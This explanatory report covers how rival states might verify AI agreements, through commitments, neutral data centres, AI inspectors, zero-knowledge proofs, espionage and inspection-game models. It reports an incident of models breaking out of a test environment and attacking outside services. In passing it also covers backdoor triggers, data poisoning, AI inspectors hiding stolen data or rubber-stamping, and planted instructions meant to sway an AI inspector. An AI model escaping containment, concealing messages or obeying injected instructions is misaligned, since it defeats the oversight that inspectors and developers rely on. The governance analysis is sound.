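The inspecting side now picks a segment at random, such as number 6,214. The host hands over that record and the 14 other hashes needed to recalculate the final hash. (Fourteen rounds of pairing are enough for up to 16,384 records.) If the result matches the hash the inspecting side already has, the record is the original. The other 9,999 records stay secret. Each segment must start from the weights the previous one ended with, so checking two neighbouring segments also shows whether the host secretly did extra training between them.

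A commitment keeps the host from secretly changing its record later, but the record may have been false from the start, so inspectors still have to rerun the segment. The record contains the weights, so the host can't just give it to a rival. Somebody has to check it somewhere neither side can read it.

### A data centre that neither side controls

The mutually trusted data centre in the earlier example would be such a place. The Oxford report proposes that the two sides build, inspect and guard it together, preferably in a neutral third country. Its machines would rerun the chosen segments, apply the inspecting side's secret tests, and then delete the host's records.

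The machines would use confidential computing, the chip feature described earlier. Engineers from both sides would read the checking program before it ran, then use the chips' signed statements to confirm that nobody had replaced it. The check could therefore run without the host revealing its weights or the inspecting side revealing its test questions.

Sampling would keep the centre fairly small. If the run in the example occupied 100,000 chips for 90 days, 3,000 similar chips could rerun 300 of its 10,000 segments in another 90 days. If the host divided the run into 100,000 segments, 300 chips could rerun 300 of them in the same time. But the host would have to store ten times as many copies of the weights, which would take at least 200 petabytes instead of 20.

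Engineers from both governments would have to inspect the materials for a neutral centre and watch its construction from the day the foundations were laid. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow because Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure. Once the centre opened, nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device inside. That right would protect the secrets if the local army broke in, but it would also let either side stop the checks whenever it liked.

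Cutting the centre off from all outside networks would make theft harder. But if the guards' cameras send their pictures outside, that connection could also leak data, and if they don't, nobody outside can tell whether someone has tampered with the cameras.

The Oxford report says that construction of a neutral centre could plausibly start immediately, but that nobody has publicly shown how to secure one. In its assessment, no civilian AI data centre can yet withstand a serious attack by a state with capable hackers. A neutral centre would be an unusually attractive target because it would hold secrets from both rivals.

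Another option in the report is a double lock. The host's site would encrypt each new model with one key from each side, and the inspecting side would release its key only after the model passed testing. This would stop the host from using an untested model. But the inspecting side could withhold its key over an unrelated quarrel, leaving the host to train the model again. Neither government seems likely to accept this for a military model.

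### Inspectors who forget

Some questions are too vague for a fixed program to answer. For instance, people may have to judge whether a plan for using a model has a forbidden purpose. The Oxford report considers letting people read selected files inside the neutral centre and send out a single yes or no for each judgement, perhaps with a flag that both sides could see from far away. Microsoft and Huawei set a commercial precedent by letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

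These assessors would remember what they read, so the report suggests banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case, they might have to live in isolation for years, though the report says this would be unworkable in most situations.

An AI inspector would read the files, give its answer and then be erased along with everything it had read. Scher and Thiergart think that an AI evaluator trusted by both sides could check complicated properties of a model without revealing anything else, but only if AI technology develops favourably.

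Neither side would trust an AI inspector that the other had trained. The host would fear that it had learned to hide stolen information in its answers, and the inspecting side would fear that it had learned to approve everything. The two sides could train one together, using agreed data and code, and rerun parts of the training to confirm that nobody had departed from them. This wouldn't prove that the data and code were safe, because a developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase, and either side might have planted such a trigger in the training data.

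It may be easier to let the inspecting side bring its own AI and to protect the host by limiting what that AI can send out. The host would not have to trust the AI if it could send only a few yes-or-no answers, at fixed times, and both sides then watched the machines being wiped. The inspecting side would still have to worry about files containing hidden instructions that tell the AI to approve the host. The host could also receive a false "no" without an explanation, because the explanation might reveal the secret test. The host would therefore need a way to appeal, probably to human assessors.

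### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host could convince the inspecting side that a statement was true without revealing anything else, and without a neutral building. A standard example uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. A colour-blind person hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks a friend whether they were swapped. A friend who saw no difference would guess correctly 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be confident that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

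For an AI model, the host would express the computation as a huge set of equations, then prove that it has weights that satisfy the equations and match the committed hash. The system mentioned earlier takes about 44 minutes to prove one token from a small model. If generating the token takes 30 milliseconds, proving it takes almost 90,000 times as long.

Sampling makes this more feasible for inference. One machine could prove 300 randomly chosen tokens from the small model in about nine days. If proving time rose in proportion to the number of weights, one machine would need over four days per token for a trillion-weight model, so 300 machines could prove a sample of 300 tokens in that time. This is a rough extrapolation, and the larger model might not fit on the machines. Proving a whole training run is far from feasible because the run processes trillions of tokens.

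In July 2025, the Oxford report described zero-knowledge proofs as impractical at scale and unlikely to resolve most questions about AI rules. Such a proof also shows only that the host carried out a particular computation correctly, not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using the secure processor beside each AI chip, described earlier as a FlexHEG, to certify that a training run met agreed requirements without revealing its settings or exact test results. If chips with these processors were scarce, the two sides could reserve them for testing finished models. Hardware certification should need far less computing than a mathematical proof, but both sides would have to trust the processor.

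### Who makes the devices?

A rigged device could leak secrets or disable chips, which would be worse than giving a wrong answer. A tap with a hidden radio could broadcast the traffic it was supposed to protect, and a power meter could secretly record enough detail to reveal the data in a job. If a rival planted a hidden trigger in the enclosures that disable a chip when opened, the rival could switch off whole data centres in a crisis.

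Buying from a neutral country would not remove the danger. For decades, governments around the world bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and had many of its machines weakened so they could read the buyers' messages.

Inspectors could instead ask for more devices than they need and take some of them apart. Suppose a maker delivers 100 meters and the other side chooses 50 at random to dismantle. If five are rigged and the examination always finds the flaw, the chance of missing all five is about 3 per cent. If only one is rigged, the chance is 50 per cent. Random selection therefore works well when a cheat needs many rigged devices, but poorly when a single device would let a spy into the whole system. Both sides would also have to guard the remaining meters until installation, since anyone left alone with a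 meter could alter it.

Taking a device apart may not reveal a flaw if the flaw is in an advanced chip. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to the Oxford report, there is no known way to image them all without destroying the chip, or to prove that two chips are identical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* says a flaw could be, for example, in a block of the design bought from another company, in the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or in a piece of silicon swapped during packaging. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, therefore recommend combining several defences.

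Destructive testing is also part of Brundage and colleagues' proposed scheme for auditing AI companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it belongs to the highest of their four levels of assurance, which they consider not yet feasible.

One solution is to use simpler chips in the sensors. Engineers can reliably image old chips with a single layer of large transistors, and a sensor doesn't need the speed of a modern AI chip. The two countries could also make these chips together at an older factory, which would have fewer commercial secrets to protect. The Oxford report suggests publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws, since the two countries might miss some.

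Each side could also use its own devices and watch the other's. The Oxford report raises the idea of two independently designed taps producing hashes of the same traffic, with a third tap from a neutral supplier. If the first two disagreed, the third would help to show which was wrong. The network tap described earlier relies on the same principle and applies it to the hashes too. Before the hashes leave the site, a device controlled by the host evens out their timing so that the inspecting side's processor can't send secrets in the gaps between them. The inspecting side uses its own splitter to check that the host hasn't altered the hashes.

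The neutral data centre could work in a similar way. According to the *Fingerprinting* paper, inspectors could rerun the host's work on the same type of chip without trusting the chip, provided that taps controlled everything it could send out. They would also need to watch for signals sent through radio emissions, the power line or changes in temperature. But monitoring what leaves one small building is much easier than proving that thousands of advanced chips are free of hidden flaws.

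### What exists and what is still on paper

Confidential computing is the most mature of these tools, because Nvidia already sells chips with it. The Oxford report cites a practical example, published by the non-profit OpenMined in 2024, of its use in testing AI models. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offers Nvidia's confidential computing through its programming interface. Nvidia did not design the version in its H100 chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and a state can get physical access to any machine on its own territory.

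Hashing and Merkle trees are routine technology, but the network tap is still only a design. Its designers' simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Closing that gap is probably easier than it looks, since other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at full speed. The designers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* planned to publish its first design profile for such hardware in late 2026 and to support working prototypes later.

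The neutral data centre is still a proposal, as is an AI inspector that two rivals would accept. Baker and colleagues list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things engineers still have to build. Without such a cluster, inspectors could start collecting hashes from a data centre but would have nowhere to send the records the hashes were computed from.

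## What happens if each side penetrates the other's AI systems instead?

Governments that cannot yet inspect each other's data centres can still spy on them. Mutual penetration means that each side has covert access to the other's AI companies, networks or data centres. An intelligence service can get this access by recruiting a company's employee, tampering with equipment or software the company buys, or hacking its networks. Spying does not require the two sides to build a neutral data centre or agree on a definition of training. A government with good sources inside the other's laboratories might sooner learn much of what it wanted from inspections.

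### Spying and inspecting compared

| | Covert penetration | Agreed inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What the watcher sees | Whatever the spy can reach, including plans and undeclared sites, but in fragments | What the agreement covers, checked systematically |
| Whether the other side knows | Only once it finds the intruder | Yes, from the start |
| Whether the watcher can show findings publicly | Rarely, because this exposes the source | Yes, if the agreement allows it |
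| Whether the watcher can steal weights | Yes, if the access reaches them | With difficulty, if barriers release only agreed answers |
| Whether access can become sabotage | Often, because an intruder who can read a system may be able to alter it | With difficulty, because both sides examine the devices |

Spies can see more than inspectors can. An employee spying for a rival power might learn of plans for a secret data centre that inspectors at declared sites would not hear about. The Institute for Progress expects that intelligence agencies will probably have to play a large role in certifying compliance if governments make a deal before verification tools are ready.

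Covert knowledge reassures only the side that has it. Suppose China has stopped a forbidden project and an American agent confirms it. Washington can relax, but Beijing doesn't know that Washington knows, so it keeps fearing and preparing for an attack. Under agreed inspection, both governments know what the inspectors saw. If the agent finds a violation instead, Washington can't easily prove it to allies without endangering the agent.

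### What spies have taken so far

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* reports. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay, dates the theft to 2022 and 2023 and says it was probably one of many. The stolen files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. They could have helped a competitor build similar machines, but Beijing could not have learned from them what Google was training from month to month.

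American companies also complain about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of somebody else's. Lohn's *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), testimony to a commission that advises Congress, says that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes China as eroding the American lead by stealing America's best work, but Lohn says it is unclear whether the main American statutes on hacking, copyright and economic espionage prohibit distillation. A distiller uses the model much as a customer would and sees nothing that the company hasn't released. Distillation can therefore narrow the gap between rivals without making either more visible to the other.

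None of these cases involved stolen weights. The Institute for Progress thinks well-resourced, state-backed hackers could already steal model weights, and that AI companies can't currently prevent it.

Keeping a model private can make it more tempting to steal. When Lohn testified in April 2026, Anthropic was withholding from the public Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Lohn said that stealing Mythos was the only way China could learn what it could do. Companies with such models also had a backlog of thousands of newly found flaws, which would be valuable to any hacker. An agreed test in a neutral data centre could answer China's questions about the model, but it would not reduce the incentive to steal the list of flaws.

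### Which side is better at it?

Most of the public evidence about China's hacking capabilities comes from Americans. Situational Awareness cites an FBI director's claim that China's hacking operation is larger than those of all other major nations combined. Lohn traces Chinese campaigns back more than twenty years, to the Titan Rain attacks on the US government and defence contractors. Operation Aurora followed in 2009 and stole intellectual property from technology companies. In 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Lohn hears less optimism about Chinese restraint now than he remembers from that time.

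AI may increase the number of targets that hackers can attack. Lohn describes a campaign in which a Chinese attacker used Anthropic's technology to link about twenty AI models, each with its own task, and attacked real organisations. The techniques were ordinary, but the system could try many of them. Lohn thinks the risk of AI greatly boosting Chinese hacking is still more hypothetical than real.

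American officials say much less about their own spying. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into servers at Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips. Recruiting informants in China seems harder. According to later American press reports, China broke up much of the CIA's informant network between about 2010 and 2012 and killed or imprisoned many of the informants. The Institute for Progress wants American agencies to devote more effort to Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and chip companies.

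The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks China may have the easier task. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he describes security at American laboratories as shockingly lax and notes that an authoritarian state faces fewer restrictions on hunting for spies. Americans can study many finished Chinese models without spying, because Chinese companies publish the weights. But China probably sees more of American laboratories' unfinished work than the United States sees of China's.

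### Could mutual spying steady the rivalry?

An AI race is especially dangerous if one side might be about to win it in secret. If each side has sources in the other's leading laboratories, neither can hide a decisive lead for long, and both have less reason to assume the worst. Theft also shortens leads. Soviet spies in the American atomic bomb project helped Moscow test a copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, probably a year or two earlier than it could have without them.

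The American lead in AI models is already short, at about eight months by the Institute for Progress's estimate. The institute cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven more. If so, distillation has cut the lead nearly in half, though the industry has an interest in a high estimate. The institute also estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, so even if China stole the best American weights, the United States could run about ten times as many copies of the same model. That would matter a great deal if the copies were doing AI research.

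James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that penetration might also make governments more cautious about using force. A state whose military networks may contain foreign intruders can't be confident that a complex operation will work. Fearon thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides are about equally penetrated. But if only one side can break into the other's systems and disable them, it gains a military advantage, at least in the short run. The argument depends on a rough equality that neither side can confirm, because each knows only about the intruders it has found.

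The Cold War offers some support for the hopeful view. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the procedures for launching nuclear weapons while Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that no attack was coming. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer working for Britain, told London how frightened Moscow was. But spying had also helped create the fear that the two men were trying to calm. The KGB had ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing for war. By Gordievsky's account, they sent in alarming reports that they didn't believe, because headquarters expected them.

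### Why the reassurance may not last

A hacker with enough access to watch a system can often disrupt it too. In 2024, American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into American infrastructure to prepare to disrupt it in a crisis. An AI company that found a foreign intruder in its data centre would have to assume that the intruder was also preparing for sabotage. It might not know whether a government was responsible. The Institute for Progress recounts that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. If American models did the same to a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Beijing might well mistake it for sabotage by the American government.

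Covert access can also end without warning. If China discovered an agent or fixed a vulnerability in its network, Washington would lose its source of information and might suspect that China had started something it wanted to hide. Governments search hardest for spies when relations are worst, so both sides are most likely to lose access when they most need reassurance.

The watched side can also plant false evidence. In the early 1980s, the CIA learned which Western technologies Soviet spies had orders to steal. According to Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the operation, the agency then fed them flawed computer chips and designs. AI companies have similar methods. Lohn says that code leaked from Anthropic in 2026 contained a routine for poisoning models that tried to copy its product, and cites research that found 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model.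 The Institute for Progress wants American agencies to help companies mislead industrial spies. An intelligence service that knows about such tricks will trust its own sources less, even when they are right.

Better security removes whatever reassurance the spying provided, but both governments have good reasons to want it. Lohn wants Congress to require AI developers to protect their technology before they receive public support. The Institute for Progress proposes a pilot data centre built to resist state hackers, and cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a small one would cost between $37 million and $50 million. A company worried about criminals would have good reason to tighten its security, but a rival might think it was hiding an attempt to gain a decisive lead. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state can't make its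 AI programme as safe as possible from attack and also leave it vulnerable to reassure its rivals.

Even successful spying may make AI development less safe. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* refers to a model of technological races in which the leader can devote more resources to safety when its lead is large and secure. Spying tends to shorten that lead and increase hostility, and both could raise the risk of accidents. If so, a shorter lead could push laboratories to take more risks, even though it looks reassuring in a military contest.

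### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the best-known plan for building stability on mutual vulnerability, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it can succeed, rather than waiting to retaliate against an attack.

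Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument as three claims leading to two conclusions. Dividing it further makes the weak points easier to find:

- **Dominance.** A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could overpower every other state, perhaps even nuclear powers.
- **Distrust.** Rivals would not believe a promise to use it peacefully. They would also fear that its developers might lose control of it.
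- **Visibility.** Rivals would see the project coming early enough to act.
- **Sabotage.** Rivals could stop it with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missiles, because the data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and most laboratories have poor security.
- **Slow defence.** The developer could not fix these weaknesses quickly without falling behind in the race.

If all this is true, a state that starts such a project can expect others to wreck it, which gives it a reason not to start. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states will have reasons to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They want to make the threat more orderly by having governments discuss which projects might provoke sabotage, escalate in steps, and avoid sudden improvements in security that a rival could take as hostile. The clearest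 example of a project worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely without people. Hendrycks and Khoja expect verification to supplement spying later.

Critics have challenged most of these premises. Fearon doubts that superintelligence would bring dominance. Even a very capable AI, Fearon argues, would struggle to find every submarine and mobile launcher, so a nuclear-armed state could still deter an invasion. Mueller points out that China may have no interest in sabotage and might let the Americans win the race, steal the results and try to make better use of them. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a state loses about as much by abandoning its project as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat of sabotage may not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a determined state towards less dangerous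 methods and force it to spend money on protection.

MAIM also fits awkwardly with the security of model weights. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about terrorists obtaining powerful AI, so their proposal requires laboratories secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for a rival state to interfere. Security that reliably did both would be hard to design, particularly as AI makes small groups better at hacking.

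### Can rivals see enough?

Arnold's main objection is that rivals can't observe AI progress reliably enough for MAIM to work. A state could mistake ordinary activity for a bid for superintelligence (a false positive). In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a superintelligence project, when China is only building a national cloud service. A state could also miss a real bid (a false negative). This might happen if American spies missed a new model design that let China move ahead.

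Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but Arnold argues that better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model that Arnold says needed far less money and infrastructure than American equivalents. The example shows the limits of counting chips, but it is weaker evidence that states need better spies, because DeepSeek had published a technical report on R1's underlying model the month before, which gave anyone who read it some warning.

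Progress may also be too fast or too scattered to follow. American and allied companies run many laboratories, some with several sites, and a breakthrough could come before an intelligence service understood the signs. A frightened government might then attack early, and its rival, expecting this, would have a reason to attack first. Arnold adds that a state trying to avoid sabotage would use disinformation to understate its progress.

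False alarms could be common even if both sides had good intelligence services. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a real bid for superintelligence in any year. An intelligence service detects a real bid 90 per cent of the time, but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. The chance of a correct alarm in a given year is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5 per cent, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75 per cent, so more than half of all alarms would be false. If both countries used equally good services for ten years and neither made a bid, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. An alarm may therefore be strong enough evidence to justify more investigation but not sabotage.

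Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. David Abecassis had argued that an intelligence recursion might lead to superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most projections put this at months to years, which would leave time to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that a ban on advanced AI enforced by airstrikes would depend on a similar assumption, that outsiders can detect progress early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

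The reply fairly answers the charge that MAIM invented the problem, because frightened governments might attack on bad evidence even if nobody had written a theory about it. But it doesn't show that deterrence would work. A state will hold back only if it believes that cheating would provoke sabotage and honest behaviour would not, and frequent false alarms undermine the second belief. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a state has crossed the proposed line of fully automated research. The Institute for Progress describes AI taking on more research tasks with each new release, so a spy might have to judge whether people were still making the important decisions. Steps such as agreed definitions and verification would help, but they would make MAIM depend on much of the cooperation that spying was supposed to replace.

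### Would a non-interference rule help?

The 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles and missile defences relied on satellites and other national technical means of verification. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's means, or to deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded verification, but neither had to change its normal construction practices.

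Arms control rules gave the United States and the Soviet Union something specific to argue about. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. The INF Treaty later let each side ask the other to open the roofs of certain missile shelters and display the missiles to satellites. START, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons, required each side to broadcast data from its missile tests, in most cases without encryption, and to give the other side recordings.

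These rules protected observation from outside, but not spying through bribed officers or hidden microphones, although Arnold says the two countries also tacitly gave each other some leeway for spying. Satellites were easier to accept because both countries had them and knew roughly what they could show, and because a camera in orbit could not damage a missile on the ground. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the 1972 missile-defence treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, but only as analogies.

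An AI agreement could copy the satellite rule almost unchanged. Each government could promise not to jam or blind the other's satellites and not to disguise a data centre's cooling equipment or power lines. These promises would mainly help each side search for hidden sites.

The rule would not work for hacking, because a company that finds an intruder in its network can't tell from that alone whether the intruder came to watch or to attack. The intruder's government could also change the orders at any time. Companies would have to leave known security holes open to comply with a rule protecting peaceful intruders, and criminals would use those holes too. A promise never to use access for sabotage would be as hard to check as the 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets.

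Engineers can build monitoring equipment that can't be used to attack the system it observes, because it can't send anything into that system. The optical splitter described earlier does this for data cables. But someone has to install it at the data centre, and the host must know it is there and agree not to tamper with it, which makes the arrangement mutual inspection rather than mutual penetration.

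The two sides could reach a more modest understanding about how to respond when one catches the other. The escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes. If both governments accepted that ranking, they could respond to spying with expulsions and protests, and reserve stronger responses for damage to data centres. They would still need to agree how seriously to treat the theft of model weights, and finding out what an intruder had done could take weeks.

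## When does inspection make restraint worthwhile, and when does it backfire?

Agreed inspection can reassure both sides in a way that spying can't, but each side must show a rival things it would rather hide. A small model with invented numbers helps show when inspection is worth doing.

### A model with invented numbers

Two rival states can either limit their AI development or race. If both keep to the limit, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because racing is expensive and dangerous. A state that cheats without being caught in time gets T, which measures its temptation to cheat. A state caught in time gets 0, because the agreement collapses and the cheater is penalized.

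If p is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth (1 − p)T on average. A state therefore complies if

3 ≥ (1 − p)T.

If T is 5, perhaps because cheating would bring a few months' lead, p must be at least 0.4. If T is 20, because cheating might bring a lasting military advantage, p must be at least 0.85.

Inspection also lowers a state's payoff by s, the harm to its security from everything the rival learns beyond whether the state is complying. The state loses s whether or not it cheats, so s affects its decision to join but not its temptation to cheat. A state gets 3 − s by joining and complying and 1 by racing, so it joins only if s is at most 2.

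Better detection usually requires more access, so s rises with p. The table compares crude tools (s = 4p) with better tools (s = 2p).

| | T = 5 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection needed (p) | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Security cost with crude tools (4p) | 1.6, so a deal is possible | 3.4, so no deal is possible |
| Security cost with better tools (2p) | 0.8, so a deal is possible | 1.7, so a deal is possible |

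Engineers could therefore make a deal possible without improving detection at all, if they made the same level of detection less revealing.

Nobody can measure these payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which uses similar numbers, warns readers to put little weight on anything but their order. The thresholds in the table also depend on the size of the numbers, so they illustrate how the factors interact and are not estimates. The model also treats the two states as identical, has them choose only once, and ignores disputes inside each government. Domestic politics can help arms control as well as hinder it. Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

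The basic model also assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest state. If they did so one time in ten, and the accused state got 0, compliance would be worth 2.7 instead of 3. The easier deal, with T = 5, would then need p = 0.46. With crude tools, s would be 1.84 and each state would be left with 0.86, less than it could get by racing, so a deal that works without false accusations would fail.

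Researchers disagree about whether a state would gain by cheating. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing increases several risks and makes rivals more likely to race too. If that puts T below 3, a state would comply without inspectors, although it might still want evidence that its rival saw things the same way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, presents a model in which the fear of coming second keeps the players racing however large the catastrophe they might share. An agreement would have to hold even if one of the governments believed this.

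### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive, because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also show a rival how to attack. They add that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere.

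In their model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state gains more by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. The invented numbers also illustrate this. Suppose only one state opens its sites, and its rival could use what it learns to gain an extra s in a renewed race. The rival then gets 1 + s by breaking the deal and 3 by keeping it, so it keeps the deal only if s is at most 2, the same ceiling as before. The inspected state therefore has as much reason as the inspecting state to worry that the other will break its promises.

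Iraq is their most worrying example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Proving the suspension would have meant opening Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspectors mainly at these sensitive sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

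Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and there would have been no war. The evidence doesn't establish this, since many American officials wanted Saddam gone anyway. But the case shows how inspection can backfire. If China kept inspectors out of a data centre to protect military secrets, Washington might well conclude that it was hiding a forbidden training run. Negotiators could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance which rooms inspectors may not enter and what other evidence the host must provide.

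Inspection can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its air and land forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The head of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if inspections revealed the shortage, France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspectors.

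The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can make the trade-off milder. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and in any place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections either. In the second round of talks, they proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both sides knew that this would miss some violations, but they accepted a slightly lower p in the model in return for a much lower s.

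According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when it takes place near other secrets. Inspecting large data centres would expose fairly few other secrets, since civilian companies own most of them and few contain weapons. But forbidden work there is hard to distinguish from civilian work, because the same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which states want to limit military technology without losing its civilian uses. A rule that switched off most AI chips would need little intrusive inspection, but it would sacrifice a large industry, so mutual restraint would be worth less than 3.

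### How often to inspect, and when

The model takes p as given, but an inspector with limited resources has to decide how to achieve it. Mathematicians study this problem as an inspection game, in which the operator may plan a violation around the inspector's habits. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) traces the first published example to Melvin Dresher, who was thinking in 1962 about how to verify a nuclear test ban.

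In one of their examples, the inspector makes a thorough check at the end of the year and one surprise visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The best plan is to choose among those three dates at random, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A cheat who starts at the beginning of any of the first three quarters then goes undetected for 11/6 quarters on average, or five and a half months. If the inspector always came in the middle of the year, a cheat could be sure of going undetected for six months.

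Making visits unpredictable helps less here than one might expect. Adding visits helps more, but even quarterly visits would give a cheat up to three months between inspections, long enough for the 90-day hidden run in the earlier example. Visits would therefore have to be much more frequent, or instruments would have to monitor the chips between them.

In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, the operator gains d for each quarter of undetected cheating and loses b when the inspector eventually catches it. It complies only if b is more than 11/6 times d, so no inspection timetable deters it if the penalty is zero.

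An inspector who expects everybody to comply may stop visiting, which restores the temptation to cheat. One remedy is for the inspector to announce the probability of a visit, but not its date, and commit to it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, covers this kind of commitment. In the payoff model, if each visit catches a violation 90 per cent of the time, a state with T = 5 complies if the inspector commits to visiting with a probability of at least 0.45, while a state with T = 20 complies only if the probability is at least 0.95.

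Deterring cheating may require different odds of detection for different states, which is awkward for a treaty that treats its members equally. When IAEA administrators wanted a single measure of detection for states with different incentives, the statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". The United States and China would face the same difficulty if one had more to gain from cheating.

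### Breakout, and what happens after detection

Detection deters violations only if it leaves others time to respond. Breakout means leaving or violating an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond, and breakout time is how long this takes. The IAEA's version, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, ranges from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium.

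AI has no agreed figures of this kind, but breakout time depends heavily on the number of chips. The run that took 100,000 chips 90 days in the earlier example would take a million chips nine days, if they worked together as efficiently. By the earlier estimates, a million chips were about 6 per cent of the American stock at the end of 2025 and half of the Chinese stock. The side with more chips can break out faster, and an agreement that leaves large stocks running gives inspectors very little time. Putting chips in storage or slowing the links between them would lengthen the breakout time on both sides.

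Inspectors might need 20 days to notice a violation and 20 more to rule out an innocent explanation, and governments might argue for another 40. If the compliant side started its own training run only then, it would be 80 days behind. Faster detection would shorten only the first of those delays.

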